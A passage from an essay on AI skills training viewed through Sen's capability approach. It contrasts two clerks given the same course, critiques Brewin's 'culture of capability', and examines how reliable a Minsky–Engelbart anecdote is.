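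Suppose two payroll clerks, Ruth and Dan, take the same ten-week evening course on using AI to analyse accounts, and both pass with the same mark. Ruth has a laptop and free evenings to practise, and her manager lets her try the new methods at work. Within six months she can apply for analyst jobs. Dan looks after his father in the evenings and shares a computer with his children. His employer has fixed every step of his work, so he never uses what he learned and soon forgets it. Someone reviewing the training budget would count two equal successes, but only Ruth has a choice she didn't have before. To give Dan the same choice, his employer might move the course into working hours, lend him a laptop and let him change how he does part of his job.

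Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 5,000 employees for the review about things like stability, autonomy and achievement in their lives. They found large gaps by age, ethnicity and education, so the differences are not just a matter of individual luck.

Brewin doesn't always stick to Sen's idea. In the JM Finn article, a "culture of capability" means encouraging people to approach new technology positively and capably, and he advises graduates to display "the agency to thrive" when they apply for jobs. But Dan's attitude was never the problem, and if applicants have to show capability at interview, the approach rewards people like Ruth, whose circumstances already allow them to show it.

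The contrast between general capability and specific skills is also too sharp, since people usually learn how to pick up new tools by learning a few particular ones. *When jobs change* (2026), a study of about 70 million online vacancies across Europe, found that employees in fast-changing jobs are more likely to lack skills they need, and that training helps reduce the harm. This is a good argument for more training, but it doesn't show that general training works better.

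### "What are you going to do for the people?"

Brewin's panel at Greenbelt in August 2025 began from a story about Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In Greenbelt's programme note, Minsky tells a colleague in the late 1950s that "we're going to make machines intelligent" and even conscious, and the colleague asks what he is going to do for the people.

The note doesn't name the colleague, but other tellings usually attribute the reply to Douglas Engelbart, whose 1968 demonstration was meant to extend what people could do. Kevin Kelly tells it that way in *Out of Control* (1994), as a story that engineers like to repeat. The story seems to have been passed on by retelling rather than recorded at the time, so the exact words are doubtful. By the late 1950s Engelbart was working in California and Minsky was at MIT or about to join it, so "colleague" is a loose description if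 Engelbart gave the reply.

The note's dates are also inconsistent. It places the panel "seventy-five years later", which would put the conversation in 1950, the year Minsky finished his first degree. The late 1950s were less than seventy years before 2025.

The reply is consistent with Brewin's views, whether or not he made it. There is no published account of what he said on the panel, but the JM Finn article offered something like an answer a few weeks later. Most of his proposals there are for employers, schools and governments, and he asks very little of the companies that build AI.
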